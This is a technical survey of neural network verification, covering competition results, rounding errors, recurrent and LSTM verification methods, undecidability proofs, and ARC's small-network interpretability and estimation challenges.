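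The vision transformers show how far verification methods are from handling the networks now in common use. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others, a step called attention. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so splitting on ReLU units no longer reduces the network to linear formulas. To make verification feasible, the α,β-CROWN team built transformers with only two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These networks classified about 60% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property allowed each colour value to change by only one level out of 255. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include these problems in the main competition.

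The 2025 figures may no longer describe the best tools, because the organisers planned to present the next competition's results on 24 and 25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

### One small neighbourhood at a time

Most certificates for image classifiers cover only small changes to one image. One reason is that the computation needed for a proof rises steeply with the size of the permitted change, as it did for ACAS Xu.

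Another reason is that the specification is clear only for small changes to an image. A photograph almost identical to one of a stop sign should get the same label. But if every pixel may change by half the brightness range, some of the permitted images will show no sign at all, and the correct label is no longer clear.

Collecting more certificates does not solve the problem. A certificate that allows each colour value to change by one brightness level covers three of that value's 256 levels. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so covering every possible image would take (256/3)³⁰⁷², or more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰, certificates. Nearly all of those images would be meaningless noise. Covering only the realistic ones would be enough, but no one has precisely defined a realistic image.

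A verifiable accuracy of 90% means that, for each image in 90% of the test set, there is a proof that the network classifies it correctly and robustly. For a new photograph, the figure only estimates the chance that the network will do so, assuming that new photographs resemble the tested ones.

The shape of the neighbourhood matters as much as its size. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a certificate for small changes to all pixels doesn't cover it. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that proving one deliberately planted trigger pattern harmless does not prove that another pattern of similar size is harmless.

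Some of the sets in VNN-COMP 2025 are meant to represent more realistic changes. One allows a camera in a room to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or to rotate by 0.00025 degrees. Another puts a generator network in front of a digit classifier. The generator slants the digit by a variable amount, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier is right for every image the generator can produce within certain limits. Such a proof covers changes that matter to users, as long as the generator imitates them correctly, which the verifier cannot check.

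### Certificates that rounding can break

Even within the small neighbourhood it covers, a certificate may fail on the deployed network if the verifier ignored floating-point rounding. Jia and Rinard note that an attacker can exploit this to construct a misclassified image inside a region the verifier has declared safe.

Rounding can change the network's answer when two classes have nearly equal scores. Suppose a verifier proves that "stop sign" always scores higher than the next class, but the difference is only 0.0000003 for the worst image. If rounding can shift the scores by 0.000001, the deployed network may choose the other class. A verifier can avoid this by requiring a difference larger than any possible rounding error. But the error depends on the order in which the processor adds the numbers, which can vary between machines. The worst possible error also grows with the number of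 terms, and a unit in a dense layer may add thousands.

In 2025 the competition's organisers met this problem when some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The second method increased the number of answers counted as wrong, or as lacking a valid counterexample, from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either method. These are few among thousands of answers, but the tools are supposed to provide certainty. PyRAT, whose developers say its bounds allow for floating-point rounding, had only two such answers under the second method.

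A binarised network avoids most of this because its units add whole numbers, which a computer can do exactly in any order. The traffic-sign classifiers in the competition illustrate how hard it is to binarise a whole network. The two more accurate ones, which recognised 95% and 96% of the German signs, still contained 832 and 2,368 real-valued parameters. The one with only binary parameters recognised 82%, although it also worked from smaller images.

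## Recurrent speech networks: what feedback adds to the proof

An image classifier runs through its layers once, while a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence and passes its hidden state to the next step. This suits speech, because recordings vary in length. But for a recording of 100 steps, a verifier has to work through the same dense layer 100 times, and a loose bound from one pass carries into the next.

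### Unrolling the loop

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a network with a single memory unit as their example. The unit starts at 0, and at each step the network computes

new h = ReLU(h + x)

and returns the result. Every input x lies between −3 and 3, and the task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The property is true, because h can rise by at most 3 per step and so never exceeds 15.

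Unrolling replaces the loop with five copies of the unit in a row. Each copy has its own input x and receives h from the copy before it. The resulting feedforward network computes the same thing, so any verifier for feedforward networks can check it. Bounded model checking unrolls circuits in the same way.

The drawback of unrolling is that it makes the network much larger. Unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n units, so 16 memory units over 100 steps add 1,584, more than five times the size of an ACAS Xu network. If the network reads 40 numbers per step, the unrolled version also has 4,000 inputs, far too many to verify by splitting their ranges into small boxes. Even a successful proof covers only those 100 steps.

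### Guessing a bound on the memory

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by looking for an invariant. In the example, a suitable invariant is that h is at most 3(t − 1) before step t. Their program, RnnVerify, uses this invariant as follows.

1. Cut the loop by turning the memory unit into an ordinary input m, and add the time t as another input. This leaves a feedforward network that represents one step at an unknown time.
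2. Check the invariant. It holds at t = 1, when m is 0. Then ask a feedforward verifier whether m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x ≤ 3 can ever lead to a new value above 3t. They cannot.
3. Check the property. Ask whether any m that the invariant allows, with t at most 5, can give an output of 16 or more. It cannot, since m is at most 12 and x at most 3.

Both questions concern a network with one more unit than the original, however long the sequence is. If the invariant is false, the program tries a bound steeper than 3 per step. If the invariant is true but too weak to prove the property, the program tries a shallower bound. The third check can also fail because of a value of m that satisfies the invariant but never occurs in the real network, which makes the result inconclusive.

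Dense coupling complicates the search for an invariant. Take two memory units, p and q, that both start at 0 and affect each other:

new p = ReLU(p + q − x),

new q = ReLU(q − p + x).

The inputs again lie between −3 and 3. Suppose we first guess that p grows by at most 8 per step and q stays at 0. The bound on p follows from these assumptions, but the bound on q is false, because q can reach 3 in the first step. If we allow q to grow by up to 3 per step, its bound holds, but the bound on p no longer follows. In the third step, p could now reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, which exceeds its limit of 3 × 8 = 24. Raising the limit for p to 9 per step is enough for three steps, but ten steps would require a limit of 30 per step. With many units, correcting one bound can invalidate others, so RnnVerify uses an optimisation program to choose all the bounds in a layer together.

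Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each had about 220 units, but only one or two layers, of two, four or eight units each, had memory, and the rest of the network had no feedback. They tested 25 inputs at each sequence length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 properties across the six networks. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67%, and was inconclusive on the other 931. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes.

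RnnVerify was compared with unrolling on a smaller network, trained so that the unrolling tool RNSVerify could read it. Both tools proved every property for sequences of up to 20 steps, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with length. For a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not produced an answer after 24 hours.

These running times are impressive, but the properties were narrow. Each "voice sample" was a single list of 40 numbers repeated at every step, so it did not change over time as speech does. Every number could vary by 0.01. The property was that the speaker with the second-highest score would not overtake the one with the highest, so it did not cover the other 18 speakers. RnnVerify also proved fewer properties for longer sequences. Its bounds grow in proportion to t, but Jacoby and colleagues observed that the units' actual values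 usually don't grow much over time.

### Certificates for spoken words

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, verified networks that classify real recordings. These networks used long short-term memory (LSTM), the most common recurrent design at the time. An LSTM layer carries a second list of numbers, the cell state c, alongside the hidden state h:

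new c = σ(f)·c + σ(i)·tanh(g),

new h = σ(o)·tanh(new c).

Here f, i, g and o are weighted sums of the current input and the previous h. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The factor σ(f) determines how much of the old cell state remains.

These functions are curved, and the layer multiplies them together, so splitting into "on" and "off" cases no longer produces linear formulas. Ryou and colleagues' program, PROVER, bounds each product between two planes. For a product such as σ(x)·tanh(y), it finds the lower plane in three steps.

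1. Calculate the ranges of x and y, which together form a rectangle.
2. Choose 100 random points in the rectangle. A linear program then finds the plane that fits most closely under the curved surface at those points.
3. The plane may still cut through the surface between the points. Use calculus to find the worst violation exactly, and lower the plane by that amount.

The third step makes the bound sound, although the second relies on random samples.

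The tightest plane for each product does not always give the tightest bound on the final answer. An improved version of PROVER therefore computes five valid planes for each product and blends them. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so the program can adjust the weights to improve the final bound. In one small example, the network is robust if the difference between two outputs is always positive. The tightest single planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on this difference, which is inconclusive. The blended planes raised the bound to 0.01, which proves the network is robust.

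Before a speech classifier processes a recording, a fixed procedure cuts it into short frames and calculates the energy in ten frequency bands for each frame, which involves squares and logarithms. PROVER bounds these operations as well, so its certificates apply to the recording itself. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the planes that bound squares and logarithms with simple intervals, the share of spoken digits certified at one noise level fell from 70% to 20%.

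The table shows the share of recordings that PROVER certified in a set of 100 spoken digits and a set of single words from a 35-word vocabulary. Both sets contain only recordings that the network classified correctly. The limit on how much a recording can change is relative to its loudest point.

| Recordings | Allowed change | As a fraction of the loudest point | Planes | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
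| Digits | −90 dB | 1/32,000 | Single | 86% |
| Digits | −80 dB | 1/10,000 | Single | 70% |
| Words | −110 dB | 1/316,000 | Blended | 75% |
| Words | −100 dB | 1/100,000 | Blended | 46% |

At −70 dB, blending certified twice as many digits as single planes did. The digit network had two LSTM layers of 32 units and the word network two layers of 50, so both had far more memory than the speaker-recognition networks. But they classified only 84% and 80% of recordings correctly, and the digit recordings averaged just 14.7 frames.

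The permitted changes are also tiny. A 16-bit recording at full volume has about 32,768 levels on either side of zero, so both limits for the words are smaller than one level. Such a certificate does not cover any noise a listener could hear.

Ryou and colleagues tested the effects of the number of steps and the number of units separately, using networks that read an image of a handwritten digit in strips, one strip per step. With 32 units, PROVER certified 91% of the images when the network read them in four strips, but only 63% when it read them in seven. Increasing the units from 32 to 128, with four strips, did not reduce the share certified. When they changed one strip at a time, PROVER could certify larger changes to the later strips than to the earlier ones, because an approximation error in the first strip passes through all the remaining steps.

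### Splitting the units that matter most

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) adds splitting to an earlier bounding method for recurrent networks. When the bounds fail to prove robustness, the program looks at units whose incoming value may be positive or negative and estimates how strongly each affects the score of the correct class. It splits the five most influential units, earliest first. A split at an early step tightens the bounds at every later one.

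One set of tests used handwritten digits recorded as sequences of pen strokes. The program increased the permitted change in small steps until the plain bounds failed, then tried splitting at that level. The tests below used ReLU networks, and the plain bounds eventually failed on all 50 samples in each. The table shows how many of those samples splitting then verified.

| Steps | 16 memory units | 64 memory units |
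|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 35 | 15 | 6 |
| 40 | 13 | 7 |
| 45 | 5 | 3 |

A success here means only that the network is robust at the first level where the plain bounds failed, and the levels were 0.001 apart. The benefit shrinks as the sequence gets longer, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller part of the accumulated error. For small LSTM networks with 16 units, splitting succeeded in 32 of 43 cases with two steps and 8 of 50 with seven. These sequences are longer than most in the 2020 experiments, but Lin and Hong did not test speech, and their networks are much smaller than those used in practical speech recognition.

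### When errors grow and when they die out

Suppose each step multiplies the width of a bound by 1.2. After 100 steps, the bound is about 80 million times as wide (1.2¹⁰⁰). If each step multiplies it by 0.8 instead, it shrinks to about two ten-billionths of its original width.

A bound can grow like this even when the network's actual state is shrinking. Take a hidden state of two numbers, and ignore the inputs and the ReLUs:

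new h₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂,

new h₂ = 0.6h₁ − 0.6h₂.

Two steps multiply both numbers by exactly 0.72, so after 100 steps they are less than a ten-millionth of their original size. But interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation, so it multiplies the range by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 at every step. After 100 steps, its range is about 80 million times as wide as the starting range. Dense layers caused the same problem in image classifiers, but feedback repeats it at every step. Linear relaxation handles this example exactly, but undecided ReLUs in the loop would add new errors.

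A network is contracting if, whenever it receives the same input in two different hidden states, the distance between the states shrinks by at least a fixed factor c, which is less than 1. Errors then die out. If each step introduces a new error of at most e, the total after any number of steps is at most

e + ce + c²e + … = e/(1 − c).

For c = 0.8, this is five times the error of a single step. The same formula gives a robustness proof for recordings of any length. If changing the sound can move the hidden state by at most d in one step, the total shift never exceeds d/(1 − c).

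A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how far the output can move for a given change in the input. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses such bounds, and notes that exact methods for calculating the possible outputs work only for small networks.

Contraction is easy to enforce in a simple recurrent network, which computes ReLU(Wh + Ux + b). ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the network contracts if the matrix W multiplies the length of any vector by at most c. After each training update, a program can calculate W's largest stretch factor and scale W down if it exceeds c. In the two-number example, W's largest stretch factor is about 0.85. An LSTM is harder to control because the factor multiplying its old cell state depends on the hidden state.

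Contraction limits the network's memory, because the effect of an old input dies out just as an error does. With c = 0.8, at most 3.5% of a sound's effect on the hidden state remains after 15 steps, and practically nothing after 100. This might be acceptable for classifying single words, but not for a sentence whose meaning depends on how it began. Raising c to 0.99 preserves up to 37% of the effect after 100 steps, but then errors can build up to 100 times the error of a single step. A network that has to record permanently whether a certain word has occurred cannot be contracting. Its "yes" and "no" states must stay clearly apart whatever input follows, and contraction would bring them together.

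### Why no method works for every recurrent network

One of the simplest questions about a recurrent network is whether any input sequence at all gets a score of at least one half. Bollig proves that this is undecidable when the hidden units use ReLU and the output unit uses σ. The proof depends on the fact that one real number can store a string of any length. Start with h = 0, and for each new bit u compute

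new h = h/2 + u/2.

This moves the stored digits one place to the right and puts the new bit first. The string 1110 gives ½, ¾, ⅞ and then 7/16. In binary, 7/16 is 0.0111, and the digits after the point are the string in reverse.

The proof uses this to encode a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. The puzzle supplies several types of tile, each with one string of bits on top and another below. The player may use each type as often as necessary and has to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom strings match. For example:

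| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 |
| B | 110 | 10 |

Laying A and then B gives 1110 on both lines. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. A program can try longer and longer rows until it finds a match, but if none exists, it will run forever.

A recurrent network can check a proposed row of tiles by reading one tile per step. It stores the top string as a fraction p and the bottom string as a fraction q. When it reads tile B, for instance, it has to replace p with p/8 + 3/8 and q with q/4 + 1/4. After A, p is ½ and q is ¾. After B, both are 7/16, so the strings match. (Every string on the tiles starts with 1, because otherwise 1 and 01 would be stored as the same number.)

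The update depends on which tile the network reads, so Bollig gives it separate units for each tile. A unit receives −1 as a constant and +1 only when its own tile appears, so for any other tile its total is at most 0 and ReLU sets its output to 0. The network also has to turn "p equals q" into a score. The value r = (p + 1 − q)/2 is ½ exactly when the strings match, and r(1 − r) reaches its maximum of ¼ only at r = ½. The network can calculate this product with extra units, and the final layer shifts the threshold from ¼ to ½. An algorithm that answered the question about scores would therefore solve every tile puzzle.

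The hidden state can also serve as the memory of a general-purpose computer. Bollig cites a theorem by Siegelmann and Sontag that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The hidden state can store the tape as two fractions, one for the part to the left of the current position and one for the part to the right. Each step along the tape moves a digit from one fraction to the other.

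Both constructions need unlimited precision, since every stored bit takes up another binary digit. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so rounding would soon erase the older bits. Both also need sequences of unlimited length, because if the length were limited, a program could try every sequence of tiles. Bollig gives an exercise showing that the question becomes decidable if each hidden unit can only output 0 or 1. With n units, such a network has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, like a sequential circuit with n bits of memory.

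### Finite hardware and its limits

The theorem does not apply to a network running on an actual device, because real hardware is finite. But even 16 units of 32 bits each allow 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, states. Finite precision therefore makes the problem solvable in principle, but still subject to the state explosion seen in hardware verification.

An invariant can still make a proof possible, as it did for the Pentium's divider. But nobody designed a trained network's hidden state to satisfy an invariant, so a verifier has to find one. RnnVerify found invariants for networks with up to eight memory units per layer. Contraction provides an invariant automatically, for networks that can work without long memory.

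### Text generation as a loop

Language models now mostly use transformers, which apply attention to the text so far and have no recurrent hidden state. But generating text still creates a loop, because each symbol the transformer produces (a word or part of a word) is added to the prompt as input for the next. The loop ends only when the transformer produces a special end symbol, and nothing in the general definition guarantees that it will.

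The loop differs from a recurrent network's in two ways. Its memory is the whole text so far, so it grows at every step instead of having a fixed size. And each output is one symbol from a finite list, so a small numerical error has no lasting effect unless it changes which symbol is chosen, in which case all the later text may change. A verifier that cannot rule out the second-best symbol therefore has to check both continuations. If this happened at each of 100 steps, it would have to check 2¹⁰⁰ texts.

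A transformer designed by hand can be easy to verify, because each part has a known purpose and the proof can follow the design. Bollig describes one with two layers that recognises whether the brackets in a string of any length are properly matched. The first layer checks that no beginning of the string has more closing than opening brackets, and that the whole string has equal numbers of each. The second checks that the first found no violation.

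Theory so far gives little help in verifying trained transformers. The general architecture is Turing complete (it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can), so no algorithm can decide every question about what it will eventually produce. A deployed model reads only a limited amount of text at a time, which again makes the problem finite but enormous. With 50,000 symbols and room for 1,000 of them, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts. Bollig knows of only a few works on verifying transformers, and the two he cites study robustness. He considers it an open problem to find restricted types of transformer whose interesting properties a program could decide, and he asks what a useful specification for a transformer would be.

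## Networks that find the second-largest number: full understanding fails at 432 parameters

Some tasks that a recurrent network can learn have a complete specification, unlike speech recognition or language modelling. "Give the position of the second-largest number in the list" determines the right answer for every list without ties. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, trained very small recurrent networks on this task and tried to explain completely why they work. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, describes a full explanation of a network with 10 parameters, a probable one for a network with 32, and a failed attempt for one with 432.

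Each network reads a list of n numbers, one per step, and then gives every position a score:

h₀ = 0,

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + U xₜ),

scores = V hₙ.

The position with the highest score is the network's answer. With d memory units, W has d² weights, U has d and V has nd. The numbers in the list are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

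| Memory units | List length | Parameters | ReLUs after unrolling | On/off patterns, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 12 | 4,096 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 160 | 2¹⁶⁰, or 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 95.3% |

Some of these patterns cannot occur. At the first step the memory is empty, so the sign of x₀ alone determines which units are on. The 16 units of the largest network therefore have only two possible patterns at that step instead of 2¹⁶, which still leaves up to 2¹⁴⁵ patterns for the whole sequence.

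None of the three networks is always right, so a verifier could only show that each one fails the full specification. ARC instead wanted to know why each network is right as often as it is.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC requires an explanation to produce a number. A mechanistic estimate is an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights and structure rather than inferred from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function of n yes-or-no inputs. Suppose there is a rough argument that the function's average output is 0, but 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the function's known structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

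Structure can also greatly reduce the computation needed for an estimate. In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but anyone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each from about a million runs and multiply the results. ARC allows the explanation to be unreadable to people, and it could be as large as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it.

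One test compares a mechanistic estimate with sampling. The estimate passes if it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. For a network with an accuracy of 95.3%, running 10,000 random lists gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always pass this test, given suitable advice about the network's structure, which it calls the matching sampling principle. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks.

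The other test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A fact that had an even chance of being true adds one bit, and a fact that had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The total includes the surprising facts the explanation relies on and whatever it leaves surprising about the network's accuracy. Training selects one set of weights from many, and this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than that number of bits. A long list of separately checked cases therefore fails the test, even if every entry is correct.

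Both tests concern average accuracy on random lists, which is a weaker goal than a proof for all inputs. A mechanistic estimate may be too high or too low, and even with an exact figure of 95.3%, a user would not know which lists the network gets wrong. Researchers have proved lower bounds on accuracy for some very small transformers, but ARC's tests do not require such bounds.

### Ten parameters: six linear pieces

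With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it. Call its two units p and q. After the first step,

p = ReLU(x₀),

q = ReLU(−x₀),

so p − q = x₀. The second step computes

new p = ReLU(x₁ − p + q) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀),

new q = ReLU(p − q − x₁) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is new p − new q, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second is the negative of that. The first position therefore scores higher exactly when x₀ is the smaller number, which proves that the network is correct for every pair of unequal numbers.

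The trained network works the same way as the hand-built one, but its weights are less regular. ARC first rescaled the network's units so that the input weights became exactly 1 or −1. This doesn't change the network's answers, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing the outgoing weights by that number cancels the change. After rescaling, the feedback weights that are −1 in the hand-built network lie between −1 and 0 in the trained one, and those that are 1 in the hand-built network are at least 1.

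If x₀ is positive, three things can happen at the second step.

| Position of x₁ | Units on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well above x₀ | p only | Always right |
| Well below x₀ | q only | Always right |
| Close to x₀ | Both | Right except very near a tie |

Negative values of x₀ give three more cases, so the network has six linear pieces. On each piece, the difference between the two scores has the form

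a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

with a₀ and a₁ both positive. The two pieces with both units on contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer ought to change. In the hand-built network a₀ equals a₁ there. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the boundary away from the correct line by 1/4,096 of a radian.

The network is wrong only in the two thin wedges between these lines, one on each side of the origin. Together the wedges span 1/2,048 of a radian of the full circle's 2π. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to reach the same precision.

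ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four feedback weights
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four pieces with one unit on
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about as many bits, since training probably had to push a₀ and a₁ together. ARC didn't calculate that number, so the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement. The estimate of the error rate doesn't depend on that judgement.

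### Thirty-two parameters: approximate symmetries

Checking the pieces one by one takes more work with three numbers and four units, and ARC reduced that work by using symmetries. In the hand-built network for two numbers, for example, reversing the sign of both inputs exchanges p and q exactly, so only the cases with positive x₀ need checking. A trained network's symmetries are only approximate, so treating them as exact saves computation and surprise but makes the estimate less accurate.

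ARC's two estimates for the 32-parameter network exploit different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both perform about as well as sampling, whereas the analysis of the ten-parameter network did much better. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands the 32-parameter network, but is less sure than it was for the ten-parameter one. ARC still learned enough from the analysis to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy instead of 98.5%.

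### 432 parameters: a readable part and a dense remainder

A list of cases could not count as an explanation of the largest network, even if someone had time to produce it. If each of the 432 weights is a 32-bit number, the weights contain 13,824 bits, and training cannot have supplied more information than that. A list with one bit of surprise for each of 2¹⁴⁵ cases would contain more than 10³⁹ times as much.

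ARC therefore looked for units with a recognisable function. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. Writing p for unit 2 and q for unit 4, and rounding the weights, each step computes

new p = ReLU(p + q),

new q = ReLU(x − p − q).

Both units start at 0. The table shows what happens when the network reads 0.5, −1, 2 and 1.

| x | p | q | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
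| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is the largest number so far. To prove this in general, let m be the largest of 0 and all the numbers read so far, and suppose that p + q = m. Since m is never negative, the new p is m. The new q is ReLU(x − m), which equals max(x, m) − m. Their sum is max(x, m), the new maximum. So p + q = m is an invariant, like the bound on the remainder in the Pentium's divider, but ARC found it in trained weights instead of a designer's plan. Unit 2 stores the maximum up to the previous step, and unit 4 stores the amount by which the newest number raised it.

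Three more units build on these two. The identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b shows what each one computes when the network reads x:

| Unit | Approximate value after the step |
|---|---|
| 7 | The running maximum, minus x |
| 6 | The maximum without the number just before x, minus x |
| 1 | The maximum without the number two places before x, minus x |

A network can find the second-largest of ten numbers by leaving out each number in turn and taking the maximum of the rest. The maximum drops to the second-largest number when the largest is left out, and otherwise stays the same. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten maxima and is right 99% of the time. But this design needs 22 units and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network cannot be a copy of it.

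The analysis stalled there. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. It also had no way to account for the error from rounding the weights, which feedback can compound. If a weight of 1.01 were rounded to 1, for example, a stored maximum could be about 9% too large after nine steps, which could easily reverse the order of two similar numbers.

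The 432-parameter network is hard to explain even though its specification is complete, its input is only ten numbers, and, when unrolled, it has about half as many ReLUs as one of the ACAS Xu networks. A current verifier could probably prove that small changes to one given list leave the answer the same, but explaining the network's behaviour on all lists together is the hard part. The sparse part was quick to understand and the dense part was not, which suggests that dense coupling is much of the problem. But ARC did not vary the wiring separately, and this network also has more units and runs for more steps than the two that ARC explained.

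Matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough" in ARC's view, and it has published the network as a challenge.

Several readers examined the network in the comments on the study. One found that the values of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another replaced every number in the list except the two largest with 0, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its mistakes therefore seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Disabling almost any single unit sharply reduced accuracy, so almost all of the densely connected units contribute to the network's answers.

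The second reader also found that the network seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. For a given order and spacing of the two numbers, the pattern of active units is fairly stable, and the remaining steps reduce to one linear calculation. But the reader learned much of this by watching the network run, and a mechanistic estimate would have to derive it from the weights. None of the readers had produced such an estimate, and the challenge still appears to be open. When ARC announced a different contest in May 2026, it still said good estimation methods for trained networks were hard to design "even for tiny models".

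### Random networks: better than sampling, until they get deep

The networks in that contest are untrained, so their weights are random numbers. ARC hopes to learn how to analyse these networks first and then follow the changes that training makes. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied feedforward networks with fully connected layers of n units each, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The inputs are again standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate the average of each output for one particular set of random weights.

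The first layer is easy. A unit with weights w receives the weighted sum of its inputs, which is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length |w| of the list of weights. The average of its ReLU is then

|w| / √(2π) ≈ 0.4|w|,

without any sampling. The sums entering later layers are no longer exactly normal. But each adds up many small contributions, so in a wide network it is close to normal, for the same reason that the total of many dice is.

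The method, called cumulant propagation, describes the units of each layer with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from normal, and are 0 if it is exactly normal.

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the layer before.
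3. At each layer of ReLUs, approximate the new cumulants up to a chosen order K, and drop most of the higher ones.
4. Return the averages at the output.

Wu and colleagues proved that the best version reaches a given accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling, if the network is wide enough and the required error small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers. They tested ReLU networks by experiment. With 256 units per layer, the results depended strongly on depth:

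| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling, for equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once K reaches 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method's running time is often longer than sampling's, because ARC did not seriously try to optimise the program.

Every layer adds some departure from the normal distribution, and later layers pass it on. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the squared error is at most a constant times

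(L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends on K. Width reduces the error and depth increases it.

The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,700, sampling with 5,695 samples is less accurate than guessing zero. With the same amount of computation, the new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that. Such an estimate could reveal a latent fault that no test ever triggers, though it would not guarantee that the fault is absent.

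In a densely wired network, the approximation improves as layers get wider, because most of the contributions to a unit cancel in an average over random inputs. Verifiers that use interval arithmetic ignore this cancellation, so their bounds loosen with width. Part of the difficulty dense wiring caused in the earlier cases evidently comes from requiring a guarantee for the worst input.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

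ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 to find better methods. The prizes now total $150,000. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed number of operations. The rules allow any method, including sampling. The organisers have changed the shape of the networks twice.

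| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulants combined with learned networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulants, on the public leaderboard |

ARC had expected the deeper networks of Phase 1 to favour weight-analysis methods that go beyond basic cumulant propagation. Instead, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete.

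*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the strongest entries ran the network on carefully chosen sets of inputs, spread more evenly over all directions than random ones. One new mechanistic method had an error 7.94 times as large as the error from one of these sets. Team Puffi, which created the method, admits in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* that "we do not do great with this submission". The method was still an advance, with an error 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method on the same networks. The team's higher-scoring entry combined the two approaches. It analysed the first nine layers mathematically and used the result to correct a sampling estimate, which reduced the error by 17.6%.

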